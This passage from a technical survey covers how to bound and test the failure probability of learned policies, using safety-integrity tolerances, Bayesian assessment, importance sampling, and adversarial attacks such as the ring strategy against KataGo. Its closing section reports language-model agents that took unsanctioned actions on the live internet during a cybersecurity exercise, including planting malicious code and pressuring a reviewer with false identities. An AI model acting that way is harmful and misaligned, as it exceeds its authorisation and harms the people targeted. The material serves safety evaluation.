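This limit can be extremely loose. One test case is a grid world with 12 states, counting the memory needed to track the requirement. Its recurrence time is 19 steps for $\kappa = 5\%$, but the formula gives about 22 billion steps, based on the smallest transition probability of 0.2. Knowing how quickly a system settles down may therefore be far more useful to an engineer than knowing $p_{min}$.

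### Discounting later events, or waiting for the limit

Another option is to give later failures less weight. In the discounted version of LTL that Alur and colleagues study, "always safe" scores $1-\lambda^n$ if the first unsafe step is step $n$, and 1 if there is none, where $\lambda$ is below 1. They show that PAC learning is possible for such requirements without knowing $p_{min}$. The average score is the probability of avoiding a failure if the episode has a chance of $1-\lambda$ of ending at each step. With $\lambda = 0.99$, episodes last 100 steps on average.

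The drawback is that late failures barely count, as with discounted costs. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a policy that always fails at step 500 scores 99.3%, while one that fails at the first step in 1% of episodes and otherwise never fails scores 99.0%.

A discounted score $v$ does imply a bound for a fixed horizon, since a failure by step $T$ lowers an episode's score by at least $\lambda^T$:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } T) \le \frac{1-v}{\lambda^T}.$$

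A score of 99.9% with a discount factor of $\lambda = 0.99$ limits the risk to 0.27% over 100 steps and 15% over 500, but does not limit it over more than 687 steps. Discounting is therefore an implicit way of choosing a horizon.

Some algorithms offer an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that their policy approaches the best one as data grows without limit. In 2021, Alur, Bansal and their co-authors listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for all of LTL. Akshay and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2026 that achieves such guarantees. Other methods translate the requirement into rewards with adjustable settings. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) explains that the best policy for those rewards is best for the original requirement only when the settings reach a limit that no real run can reach.

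An asymptotic guarantee is little help in approving a finished policy, because it gives no numerical bound for a policy learned in a finite number of steps, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Yang and colleagues describe a more useful compromise, in which an algorithm runs for a set time and then reports the tightest margin it can prove. That margin may be 100%, which is correct but uninformative.

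### Where a value of $p_{min}$ could come from

Akshay and colleagues call a known $p_{min}$ a mild assumption because it restricts only transitions that can occur. But someone still has to supply the number, and it can't come from data because $p_{min}$ is a lower limit on the probability of those transitions. If a transition never appears in 30,000 attempts, its probability is at most about 0.01%, which is only an upper limit. The smallest frequency in a training log describes only transitions common enough to have occurred. Reliability figures are typically upper limits too, since a supplier promises that a motor fails *at most* once in a million uses, not at least that often.

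The best source for $p_{min}$ is a set of written rules. In a game like Racetrack, the rules fix the chance that a command has no effect, which determines $p_{min}$. Simulator code can also provide a value, but it may be too small to be useful. If a simulator draws one 32-bit random number per step, every possible outcome has a probability of at least one in 4.3 billion. Ruling out a single move would then take about 13 billion samples.

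Physical environments have no obvious minimum transition probability. When an engineer divides a robot's positions into cells, a path that barely clips the corner of a cell can create a transition with an arbitrarily small probability.

Knowing which moves are possible is often easier than knowing how likely the rarest one is. A robot can't pass through a wall or travel farther in one step than its motors allow. In a finite environment, this knowledge is enough to check almost-sure reachability without any samples, because the agent reaches the target with probability 1 if every state has some path to it. But it isn't enough to put a numerical limit on risk. If an agent waits in a state with two rare exits, one safe and one fatal, its risk depends on the ratio of their probabilities, which nobody can estimate before seeing either exit used.

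The five approaches therefore deal with $p_{min}$ differently. Counting failures and reweighting old episodes both avoid it by fixing a horizon.

An engineer using a learned model can either keep unseen moves in the interval model or use $p_{min}$ as a cutoff and account for the moves it excludes. If each state has at most $k$ unmodelled moves, each with a probability below $p_{min}$, they add at most $kTp_{min}$ to the risk over $T$ steps. With ten such moves per state, a cutoff of one in a million and 1,000 steps, the added risk is at most one percentage point.

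Certificates usually derive the possible moves from equations of motion. For instance, the impossibility results do not apply to the infinite-time method of Wu and colleagues because it assumes known equations and a known range of disturbances.

A shield depends on the same knowledge of the environment as the model behind it, but a run-time monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can at least detect when that knowledge is wrong. Detection helps only if the first unexpected movement is not already an accident.

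## How low the risk should be, and how low it can be shown to be

With a fixed horizon, a tester can bound the violation probability without knowing $p_{min}$, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. Most examples so far have used tolerances between 0.1% and 5% per episode. At 0.1%, a fleet that completes three million episodes a year would have about 3,000 violations a year, so a real tolerance may have to be thousands of times smaller. Aviation authorities set such limits for airliners, but the operator of a delivery robot may have to choose a limit and justify it.

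### Three ways to set the tolerance

Safety engineers often start from an absolute limit on dangerous failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more a system must reduce risk, the higher the level it needs.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in constant use | Chance of failure per use, for systems that rarely act |
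|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |

Airliners have a stricter limit of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many critical systems on board. The requirement excluded software faults. They object that engineers have no good reason to exempt software if they treat every other risk numerically.

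A second approach compares the agent with whatever it replaces. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, uses human drivers as the benchmark. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives a tolerance of about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ for a ten-mile trip. The benchmark depends on what it includes. The death rate includes motorcycles, whose fatality rate is about 20 times the average. The reported injury rate is 77 per 100 million miles, but an estimate that includes unreported injuries is 103. A comparison can also justify a fairly high tolerance. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

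The third approach weighs harm against benefit. Under a British principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that ALARP calls for engineers to quantify the risk wherever they can, because those who merely follow a standard may miss worthwhile improvements. Suppose a robot already meets its tolerance, but a better shield would prevent three more collisions a year. If each collision does £50,000 of harm and the shield costs £10,000 a year, ALARP still requires it.

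Delay can also cause harm. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. They found that introducing the cars earlier, and so letting them improve sooner, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The argument depends on the cars improving after they are introduced. It also adds up lives across the whole population, although the pedestrians injured by early cars may not be among the people saved later.

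### Dividing a yearly limit among trips and requirements

A fleet operator usually thinks in accidents per year, but a tester needs a violation probability per episode. Suppose an operator has 200 delivery robots that each make 50 trips a day, 300 days a year, for a total of 3 million trips a year. The operator will accept an average of 0.1 serious injuries a year and reserves half of this for causes outside the policy, such as brake failures and staff mistakes. The operator divides the remaining 0.05 injuries a year among three safety requirements for the policy.

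| Requirement | Serious injuries allowed per year | Chance that a violation causes one | Violations allowed per year | Tolerance per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hit a person | 0.03 | 1 in 50 | 1.5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Never enter the road | 0.015 | 1 in 200 | 3 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Never drop the load | 0.005 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Expected numbers of injuries add even if violations tend to happen together, so the allocations still add up correctly. The least certain column gives the chance that a violation causes an injury. If one collision in ten causes a serious injury instead of one in 50, the first tolerance drops from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$ per trip. With 20-minute trips, $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per trip equals $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is in the range for SIL 1, the least demanding level.

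The three requirements must also share the error allowance, as saved versions of a policy do. The same test trips can check all three, but dividing a total of 5% equally among them would raise the number of clean trips needed from 6 million to 8.2 million. An unequal division needs only 6.1 million. After that many clean trips, the first bound uses 4.7 percentage points of the allowance, and the other two together use less than 0.3 because their tolerances are looser. Even so, 6.1 million trips would take the whole fleet two years.

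### How small the error allowance should be

Conventions for $\delta$ vary. Kalra and Paddock note that 95% and 99% confidence are common, but that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. To show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a self-driving fleet must drive 64 million miles without a death for 50% confidence, 275 million for 95% and 422 million for 99%. At 50% confidence, a fleet with exactly the human death rate would pass the test half of the time.

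In a zero-failure test, policies far above the tolerance are much less likely to pass than policies just above it. If a policy at the tolerance passes with probability $\delta$, one with twice that violation probability passes with probability about $\delta^2$. With $\delta = 5\%$, that is 0.25%. If the test is valid, a wrongly approved policy is therefore most likely to be only slightly over the tolerance.

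If a wrong approval would be 99 times as bad as a wrong rejection, it makes sense to approve a policy only when the chance that it is unacceptable is below 1%. But, as with Seldonian algorithms, $\delta$ doesn't limit the share of approved policies that are unacceptable. That share also depends on how good the candidates are.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1%, and half of the candidate policies have a violation probability just above it while the other half have one of 0.05%. With $\delta = 5\%$, the unacceptable policies pass 5% of the time and the acceptable ones pass 22% of the time, so 18% of approved policies are unacceptable. Cutting $\delta$ to 0.1% reduces that share to 3%, but then only 3% of the acceptable policies pass. If the acceptable policies have a violation probability of 0.01% instead, the stricter test approves half of them, and only 0.2% of approved policies are unacceptable.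 A small $\delta$ therefore works best when developers aim for a violation probability far below the tolerance.

### Where testing runs out

A few million test miles can be enough for ordinary crashes and injuries, but deaths are far rarer and require many more. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock call a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

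Aviation's limits are much harder to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the tester would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

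Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

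Fixing each failure as it appears takes too long to bring the risk down to the required level, because the most frequent faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach aviation's limit, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. A developer who retrains an agent after every failure would likewise wait longer and longer to find the next one. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault. Retraining a network carries the same risk.

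Running two policies side by side, so that an accident happens only if both fail, reduces the risk by less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Suppose 1% of episodes are hard, and each policy fails in 1% of the hard episodes and in no others. Each then has a violation probability of $10^{-4}$. If they failed independently, both would fail in one episode in 100 million. But they face the same hard episodes, so even if their failures are independent within those episodes, both fail in one episode in a million, which is 100 times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written versions of a program failed together for similar reasons.

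Simulation is the best way to run enough episodes, because many policies can now run in simulators much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in faster testing, because a flight controller handles at least ten inputs a second and testing each one usually took at least as long as using it. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $10^{-9}$ per hour requires about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would cover that in 125 days. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had by then covered over 10 billion miles in simulation, compared with over 20 million on roads. However, simulated driving cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. If that hazard causes one crash in 10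 million hours, it alone exceeds the limit a hundredfold.

### What standards require of learned components

Standards respond to this gap mainly by requiring several kinds of evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list the main ones for self-driving vehicles:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it. The rating determines how rigorous development and checking must be.
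- ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, for example when a network fails to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual pose.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both of these to AI components in vehicles.
- ANSI/UL 4600 provides a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim.

Following these standards doesn't by itself produce a bound on the violation probability. Developers use severity and exposure ratings to decide how carefully to work, but there is no fixed way to convert careful work into a failure rate. IEC 61508 does have numerical limits, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4. However, another part of the standard acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

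### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference puts a number on evidence from outside the test. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which can contain assumptions that nobody intended to make. When a test has few or no failures, these assumptions can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues instead ask for three numbers that an assessor may be able to justify:

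- a goal $p_0$, stricter than the tolerance, that the developers were trying to reach;
- the confidence $\theta$, before the test, that the system meets this goal;
- a lower limit on the failure rate that no real system could beat, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Many priors fit these numbers, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. If the test has no failures, this worst-case prior allows only two possibilities. The system either just meets the goal, with probability $\theta$, or is just above the tolerance. After $n$ miles without a failure, the assessor can claim the tolerance with confidence $1-\delta$ if

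$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{n} \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

The first factor is the odds before the test that the system meets its goal, and the second is the evidence from the test. In one example, the tolerance is the human fatality rate and the goal is a hundredth of that rate. The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. If $\theta$ is 90%, they start at 9 to 1, so the test must raise them by a factor of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If $\theta$ is 10%, they start at 1 to 9, so the test must raise them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

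The main objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, so passing is weak evidence on its own. An assessor who starts with $\theta = 95\%$ doesn't need to test.

The value of $\theta$therefore needs strong support, which is hard to get from a good record with earlier systems. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems that all met the goal, but showing by testing that one of them did would take about 27 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more practical source of support, a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by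 conventional methods. A shield with a proof could play this role for a learned policy.

The method also can't support a bound below the goal $p_0$, however long the test, because the assessor has stated no belief about how far below $p_0$ the risk might be.

#### When a failure occurs

After a single failure, the most sceptical prior becomes one in which a system that met its goal has the lowest possible failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile. Such a system would almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the goal was not met. With $\theta = 90\%$ and one death, showing a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

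Salako and Muhammad show that the level of detail in the records matters too. They consider a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If the assessor knows from the records only that one failure occurred, enough failure-free operation will restore confidence. But if the assessor also knows which kind of failure it was, confidence can drop to zero and never recover, because the worst-case prior can then be one in which a good monitor never makes that kind of error. Setting a separate lower limit for each kind of error makes recovery possible again.

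Vague records can thus support a stronger claim than detailed records of the same events, even though both analyses are meant to be conservative. The example also shows a weakness of the method, since whether recovery is possible at all depends on an assumption about extremely small probabilities, which nobody can check directly.

#### Reusing evidence and extending it in stages

Evidence about an earlier version helps only if the new version is very likely to be at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

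*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a vehicle moves to a new setting. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence only from 84.4% to 89.9%.

Aviation deals with the shortage of early evidence by making limited claims first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that a new aircraft type may have only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series has made over 62 million flights. At the start, regulators need enough evidence for perhaps the first six months and a small number of aircraft, rather than for the type's whole lifetime. Safe operation during that period then supports a claim about a larger fleet.

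This argument relies partly on confidence that the software has no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect self-driving software built on machine learning to be fault-free. Starting with a small fleet still limits the harm if the first claim about a learned policy is wrong, but without that confidence, the policy's early safe operation supports weaker predictions.

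### Making rare failures more common in the test

A tester who can control a simulator can use importance sampling instead of waiting for rare failures to happen by chance. This method makes dangerous conditions more common in the test, then corrects for the change with weights. The weights are like those used for a baseline's old episodes, except that here the environment changes and the policy stays the same.

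Suppose a robot fails in 10% of episodes on icy floors and never on dry ones, and the floor is icy in one episode out of 10,000. Its violation probability is $10^{-5}$, so seeing 100 failures would take about 10 million ordinary episodes. If the tester makes half of 2,000 simulated episodes icy, about 100 of them will end in failure. Each icy episode has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$, and the estimate is

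$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2{,}000} = 10^{-5}.$$

This test is about as precise as the ordinary one but takes 5,000 times fewer episodes. Its estimate is unbiased if the tester knows how common ice is and the test conditions include every situation in which a failure is possible. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states the second condition in general form.

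The tester ran only 1,000 episodes on dry floors, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate there is 0.3%. Without other evidence that dry floors are safe, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is also about 0.3%, or 300 times the estimate. Ruling out a failure rate above $10^{-5}$ on dry floors still takes about 300,000 dry episodes. Any test that makes some situations more common must make others less common, so no choice of test conditions beats ordinary sampling for every possible kind of failure. Importance sampling gives a large speed-up only when the tester knows where the failures are.

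#### Learning where to look

In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed learning this from the agent's own training. Early versions of an agent fail often, and a second network learns from their episodes to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. Sampling conditions according to these predictions, with none excluded, and then applying the weights gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Running only the conditions with the highest predictions can find failures, but it doesn't give such an estimate.

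Using a predictor trained on the failures of earlier versions of the policy to choose test situations was orders of magnitude faster than ordinary testing, both in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot. The method works when the finished policy fails in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. If training has removed the old weaknesses and created a new one, the predictor steers testing away from the new weakness.

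*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling to test a policy that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs on Go2, a four-legged robot. Ordinary testing would need about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure, far more than a budget of 50 runs on the physical robot. The method gives every scenario some chance of appearing in the test. Each episode needs only one weight if the method changes just the starting state, but if it changes every step, the weights multiply and can become extreme, as they can when reusing a baseline's data.

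*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) goes further and calculates a PAC bound. It first searches the starting states for a region prone to failure, then draws extra samples from that region. It still draws some samples from ordinary conditions, which limits how large any importance weight can be. If a tenth of the samples come from ordinary conditions, no weight can exceed 10. But outside the failure-prone region, 10,000 samples are then only as informative as 1,000 ordinary ones.

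The agent's own random choices can also cause a rare failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such a failure by slightly changing the parameters of the agent's network so that a chosen event becomes more likely. The training procedure balances making the event more likely against keeping the estimate stable. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and more than 300 events, all of which had independent reference probabilities. Some of these probabilities were as low as $10^{-9}$, at which ordinary sampling would need about a billion runs to see the event once. The method requires access to the network's parameters. It also requires a measure of how close the agent came to the event, so someone has to specify the event in advance.

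#### Splitting a rare event into stages

Another method, importance splitting, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The tester ranks states by how close they are to a failure and divides the route to failure into levels. When a run reaches a new level, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there. Multiplying the fractions of runs that get from each level to the next gives an unbiased estimate of the violation probability.

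Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and a run must pass through six levels to reach it, with a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before. With 1,000 runs per level, or 6,000 in total, the estimate has a typical error of about 23%. Ordinary testing would need about 18 million episodes to be as precise. This is an ideal case, because it assumes that a run's chance of reaching the next level doesn't depend on how it reached the current one.

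The ranking of states doesn't affect whether the estimate is unbiased, but it largely determines the speed-up. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) addresses failures that depend on unlucky timing, such as a repair that takes longer than the backup battery lasts. Earlier automatic rankings were ineffective for such failures because they ignored how long each process had been running, so the new method includes these times in its ranking. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) notes that splitting often requires careful design of the levels. Splitting also helps little with sudden failures, because they have no intermediate stages. It also requires restarting from saved states, which a tester usually can't do with a physical robot.

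#### Searching without estimating

Adaptive stress testing only looks for failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for every unlikely disturbance, so it learns to find the most probable way for the system to fail.

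A search for disturbances that make the policy fail can give engineers a failure to study and fix. The failure can also prove that the policy is unacceptable. If the disturbances come from a finite list with known probabilities, and the search finds a failing sequence whose probability is $10^{-6}$, the violation probability is at least $10^{-6}$, which is too high for a tolerance of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. But a search that finds no failure gives no upper bound on that probability, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure that exists.

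## Whether the bound still holds in use

A bound applies to the conditions under which it was derived. If a tester shows that a policy fails in at most 0.1% of episodes, the result covers only the policy, environment, mix of starting positions and definition of failure used in the test. Any of these can change once the agent is in use. Marzari and colleagues list distribution shift, a change in how often different situations occur, among the conditions in which neural policies can behave unsafely. An agent can amplify such a shift, because one unexpected movement may take it into states it never reached during the test.

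### From the simulator to the real robot

Suppose a simulated delivery robot completes 30,000 episodes without a violation. Its violation probability in the simulator is then at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, but the simulator may have the wrong friction or leave out a hazard. A few real runs can connect the two if the engineer pairs each one with a simulated run that has the same starting position, obstacles and load. A real run fails either together with its simulated twin or alone, so

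$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \Pr(\text{the real run fails and its simulated twin doesn't}).$$

If none of the 300 pairs failed only in reality, the last term is at most 1% with 95% confidence. The real robot's violation probability is then at most 1.01%, with a total error allowance of 10%. But 300 real runs without a failure would support a bound of 1% on their own. When failures are rare, the simulated runs don't improve the bound, because the rule of three still applies to failures that occur only in reality.

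Pairing is more useful for estimating a fairly high failure rate. The engineer takes the rate from a large number of simulated runs and adds the average difference between the paired outcomes. If a robot fails in 20% of real runs, 100 real runs alone give an estimate with a typical error of 4 percentage points. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in only 2% of pairs, pairing reduces that error to about 1.4 points. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take 800 real runs.

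To get a much lower bound, the engineer needs a physical limit on how wrong the simulator can be. Suppose the robot can never stray more than 10 cm from its simulated path. The engineer can then count a simulated episode as a failure whenever the robot comes within 10 cm of an obstacle. If 30,000 simulated episodes pass this stricter test, the 0.01% bound covers the real robot too. But the argument depends on the 10 cm limit. A single real run could disprove that limit, but after 300 real runs within it, the chance that the robot strays further could still be as high as 1% per run.

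### When the environment changes

Floors get wet and tyres wear down, so even an accurate model goes out of date. One remedy is an interval model with ranges wide enough to include future changes as well as sampling error. In the four-state chain, suppose the chance of moving from A to B could rise from 20% to 30%, and the chance of a fall from B from 5% to 10%. The worst-case violation probability is then 4.1%, compared with 1.23% for the original chain. This bound holds even if the probabilities keep changing within their ranges. But data from dry floors can't show how wide the ranges must be to cover wet ones, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

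The theorem behind SPoRt offers a remedy that doesn't require a model. It applies to changes in the environment as well as in the policy. Let $\alpha_0$ be the largest factor by which any starting state becomes more likely, and let $\alpha_t$ be the same for any combination of action and response at step $t$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon_{\text{old}}\,\alpha_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t.$$

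A change in the distribution of starting states multiplies the bound only once, however long the episode. If the old bound is 0.1% and no starting state becomes more than twice as likely, the new bound is 0.2%. A change in the dynamics compounds at every step, as a change of policy does. If no transition becomes more than 1.02 times as likely, the 0.1% bound rises to 0.27% over 50 steps, or to 0.54% if the starting states also change as above.

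Cloete and colleagues require the engineer to know in advance that every possible change stays within these limits, but even ordinary changes can exceed them. Suppose gusts push a drone by normally distributed amounts. If the average gust becomes slightly stronger, there is no limit to how many times more likely the most extreme gusts become, so no value of $\alpha$ is large enough. Ruling out gusts beyond three standard deviations makes $\alpha$ finite. But if the average then shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, $\alpha$ is about 1.34, which multiplies the old bound by more than two million over 50 steps.

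A proof that covers a whole region of inputs doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. Marzari and colleagues consider such proofs well suited to uncertainty from noisy sensors or errors in estimating the agent's state. A certificate also stays valid when the starting position changes, although the bound must then use the value of $V$ at the new position. Neither proof covers changes that the engineer left out of the specification, but a run-time monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can detect some of these.

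### When learning resumes

Further training can change a policy abruptly. In Q-learning, suppose the value of hurrying in some state rises from 5 to 5.5, while the value of stepping carefully stays at 5.2. The agent then switches from never hurrying in that state to always hurrying. No finite $\alpha$ covers this change, so the old bound no longer applies.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the new policy and test it again, but this is practical only for a loose tolerance. Testing against a tolerance of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trips, so the delivery fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day could test a new version every day. For a tolerance of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the test would take the fleet about two years, and developers who retrained the policy every night would replace each version long before its test was finished.

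Frequent updates also use up the error allowance, as testing many saved versions does. At a tolerance of 0.1%, a single version needs 2,995 clean trips to keep the error allowance at 5%. If 365 versions a year must share that 5%, each needs about 8,900.

A shield whose proof covers every policy remains valid when learning resumes. The bound SPoRt gives in advance also holds if every new version of the policy stays within the limit on how far it can depart from the baseline.

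An agent can also change its behaviour without further training if it keeps a memory between episodes. A robot that records where it has found obstacles may take different routes after 10,000 trips than it did after 100. Early trips are then poor evidence about later ones. The engineer can avoid this by clearing the memory before each episode, both in testing and in use, or by treating the robot's whole working life as one episode.

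### An opponent who looks for failures

Random changes are rarely the worst possible ones. In the VESPA experiment, one CartPole policy failed from about one in eight million random starting states, but an opponent who knows the dangerous states and can choose one can make the policy fail every time. If the opponent can make any starting state at most 1,000 times more likely, SPoRt's formula limits the risk of failure to 0.012%.

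The best-known example comes from Go. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that had learned mostly by playing against itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. The opponent was weak enough for human amateurs to beat, but it steered KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, such as those with large ring-shaped groups of stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

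Testing against ordinary opponents would hardly ever produce such positions. A thousand test games against one opponent can bound the chance of losing to that opponent, but not the chance of losing to an opponent that someone trains later.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three ways to fix the weakness: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring strategy. A developer who retrains a policy until a known attack fails should therefore test it against an attacker trained against the new version, though passing that test can't rule out a stronger attacker.

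Wang and colleagues trained their opponent with the ability to query KataGo's network, which a real attacker may not have. But the opponent also sometimes beat other strong Go programs it hadn't trained against, so keeping a network secret reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

To compute a bound that holds against every opponent, the solver assumes that the opponent makes the most dangerous move in each state, much as it picks the worst probabilities in an interval model. This works for small models but not for a game like Go, which has about $10^{170}$ legal positions. With a robust invariant set, like those that Wu and colleagues compute, there is no need to list the opponent's strategies, because the agent stays in the set under any disturbance within the assumed range.

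### When the requirement misses the harm

A policy can also meet its requirement and still cause harm. A delivery robot may never hit a person but often stop across a wheelchair ramp, forcing people into the road. It may leave a parcel on a staircase, where someone trips over it an hour after the episode ends. A dosing policy can avoid low blood sugar by giving too little insulin.

The relationship between the requirement and the harm has the same form as the one between simulation and reality:

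$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \Pr(\text{violation}) + \Pr(\text{harm without a violation}).$$

The methods for bounding a violation probability cover only the first term. If the first term is 0.01% and the second is 2%, proving a lower violation probability makes almost no difference to safety.

Bounding the second term requires observers who look for any kind of harm, not just the kinds listed in the requirement. If they watch 300 trips, and for some time after each one, and find no harm outside the requirement, the term is at most 1% with 95% confidence, assuming they would recognise such harm. If they find a new kind of harm, the engineer can add it to the requirement, but the old tests count towards the new requirement only if their records show whether that harm occurred.

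### Language-model agents

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and command lines. An episode is one attempt at a task, and an action is a piece of text or a command. The state includes everything the model has read and written during the attempt, and the state of every computer it can reach. Nobody can list all these states or write down their transition probabilities, so methods that require a model of the environment mostly don't apply.

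The advance bound in SPoRt needs no such model, but it grows with the number of steps. A language model writes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words. If each token counts as a step and an update makes any token at most 0.1% more likely, the bound after 10,000 tokens is still about 22,000 times the old one.

Evaluators can still count failures, but longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to do harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. When employees began to use it, they saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

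#### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it.

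The table gives 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for these results, with 2.5% of the error allowance at each end.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
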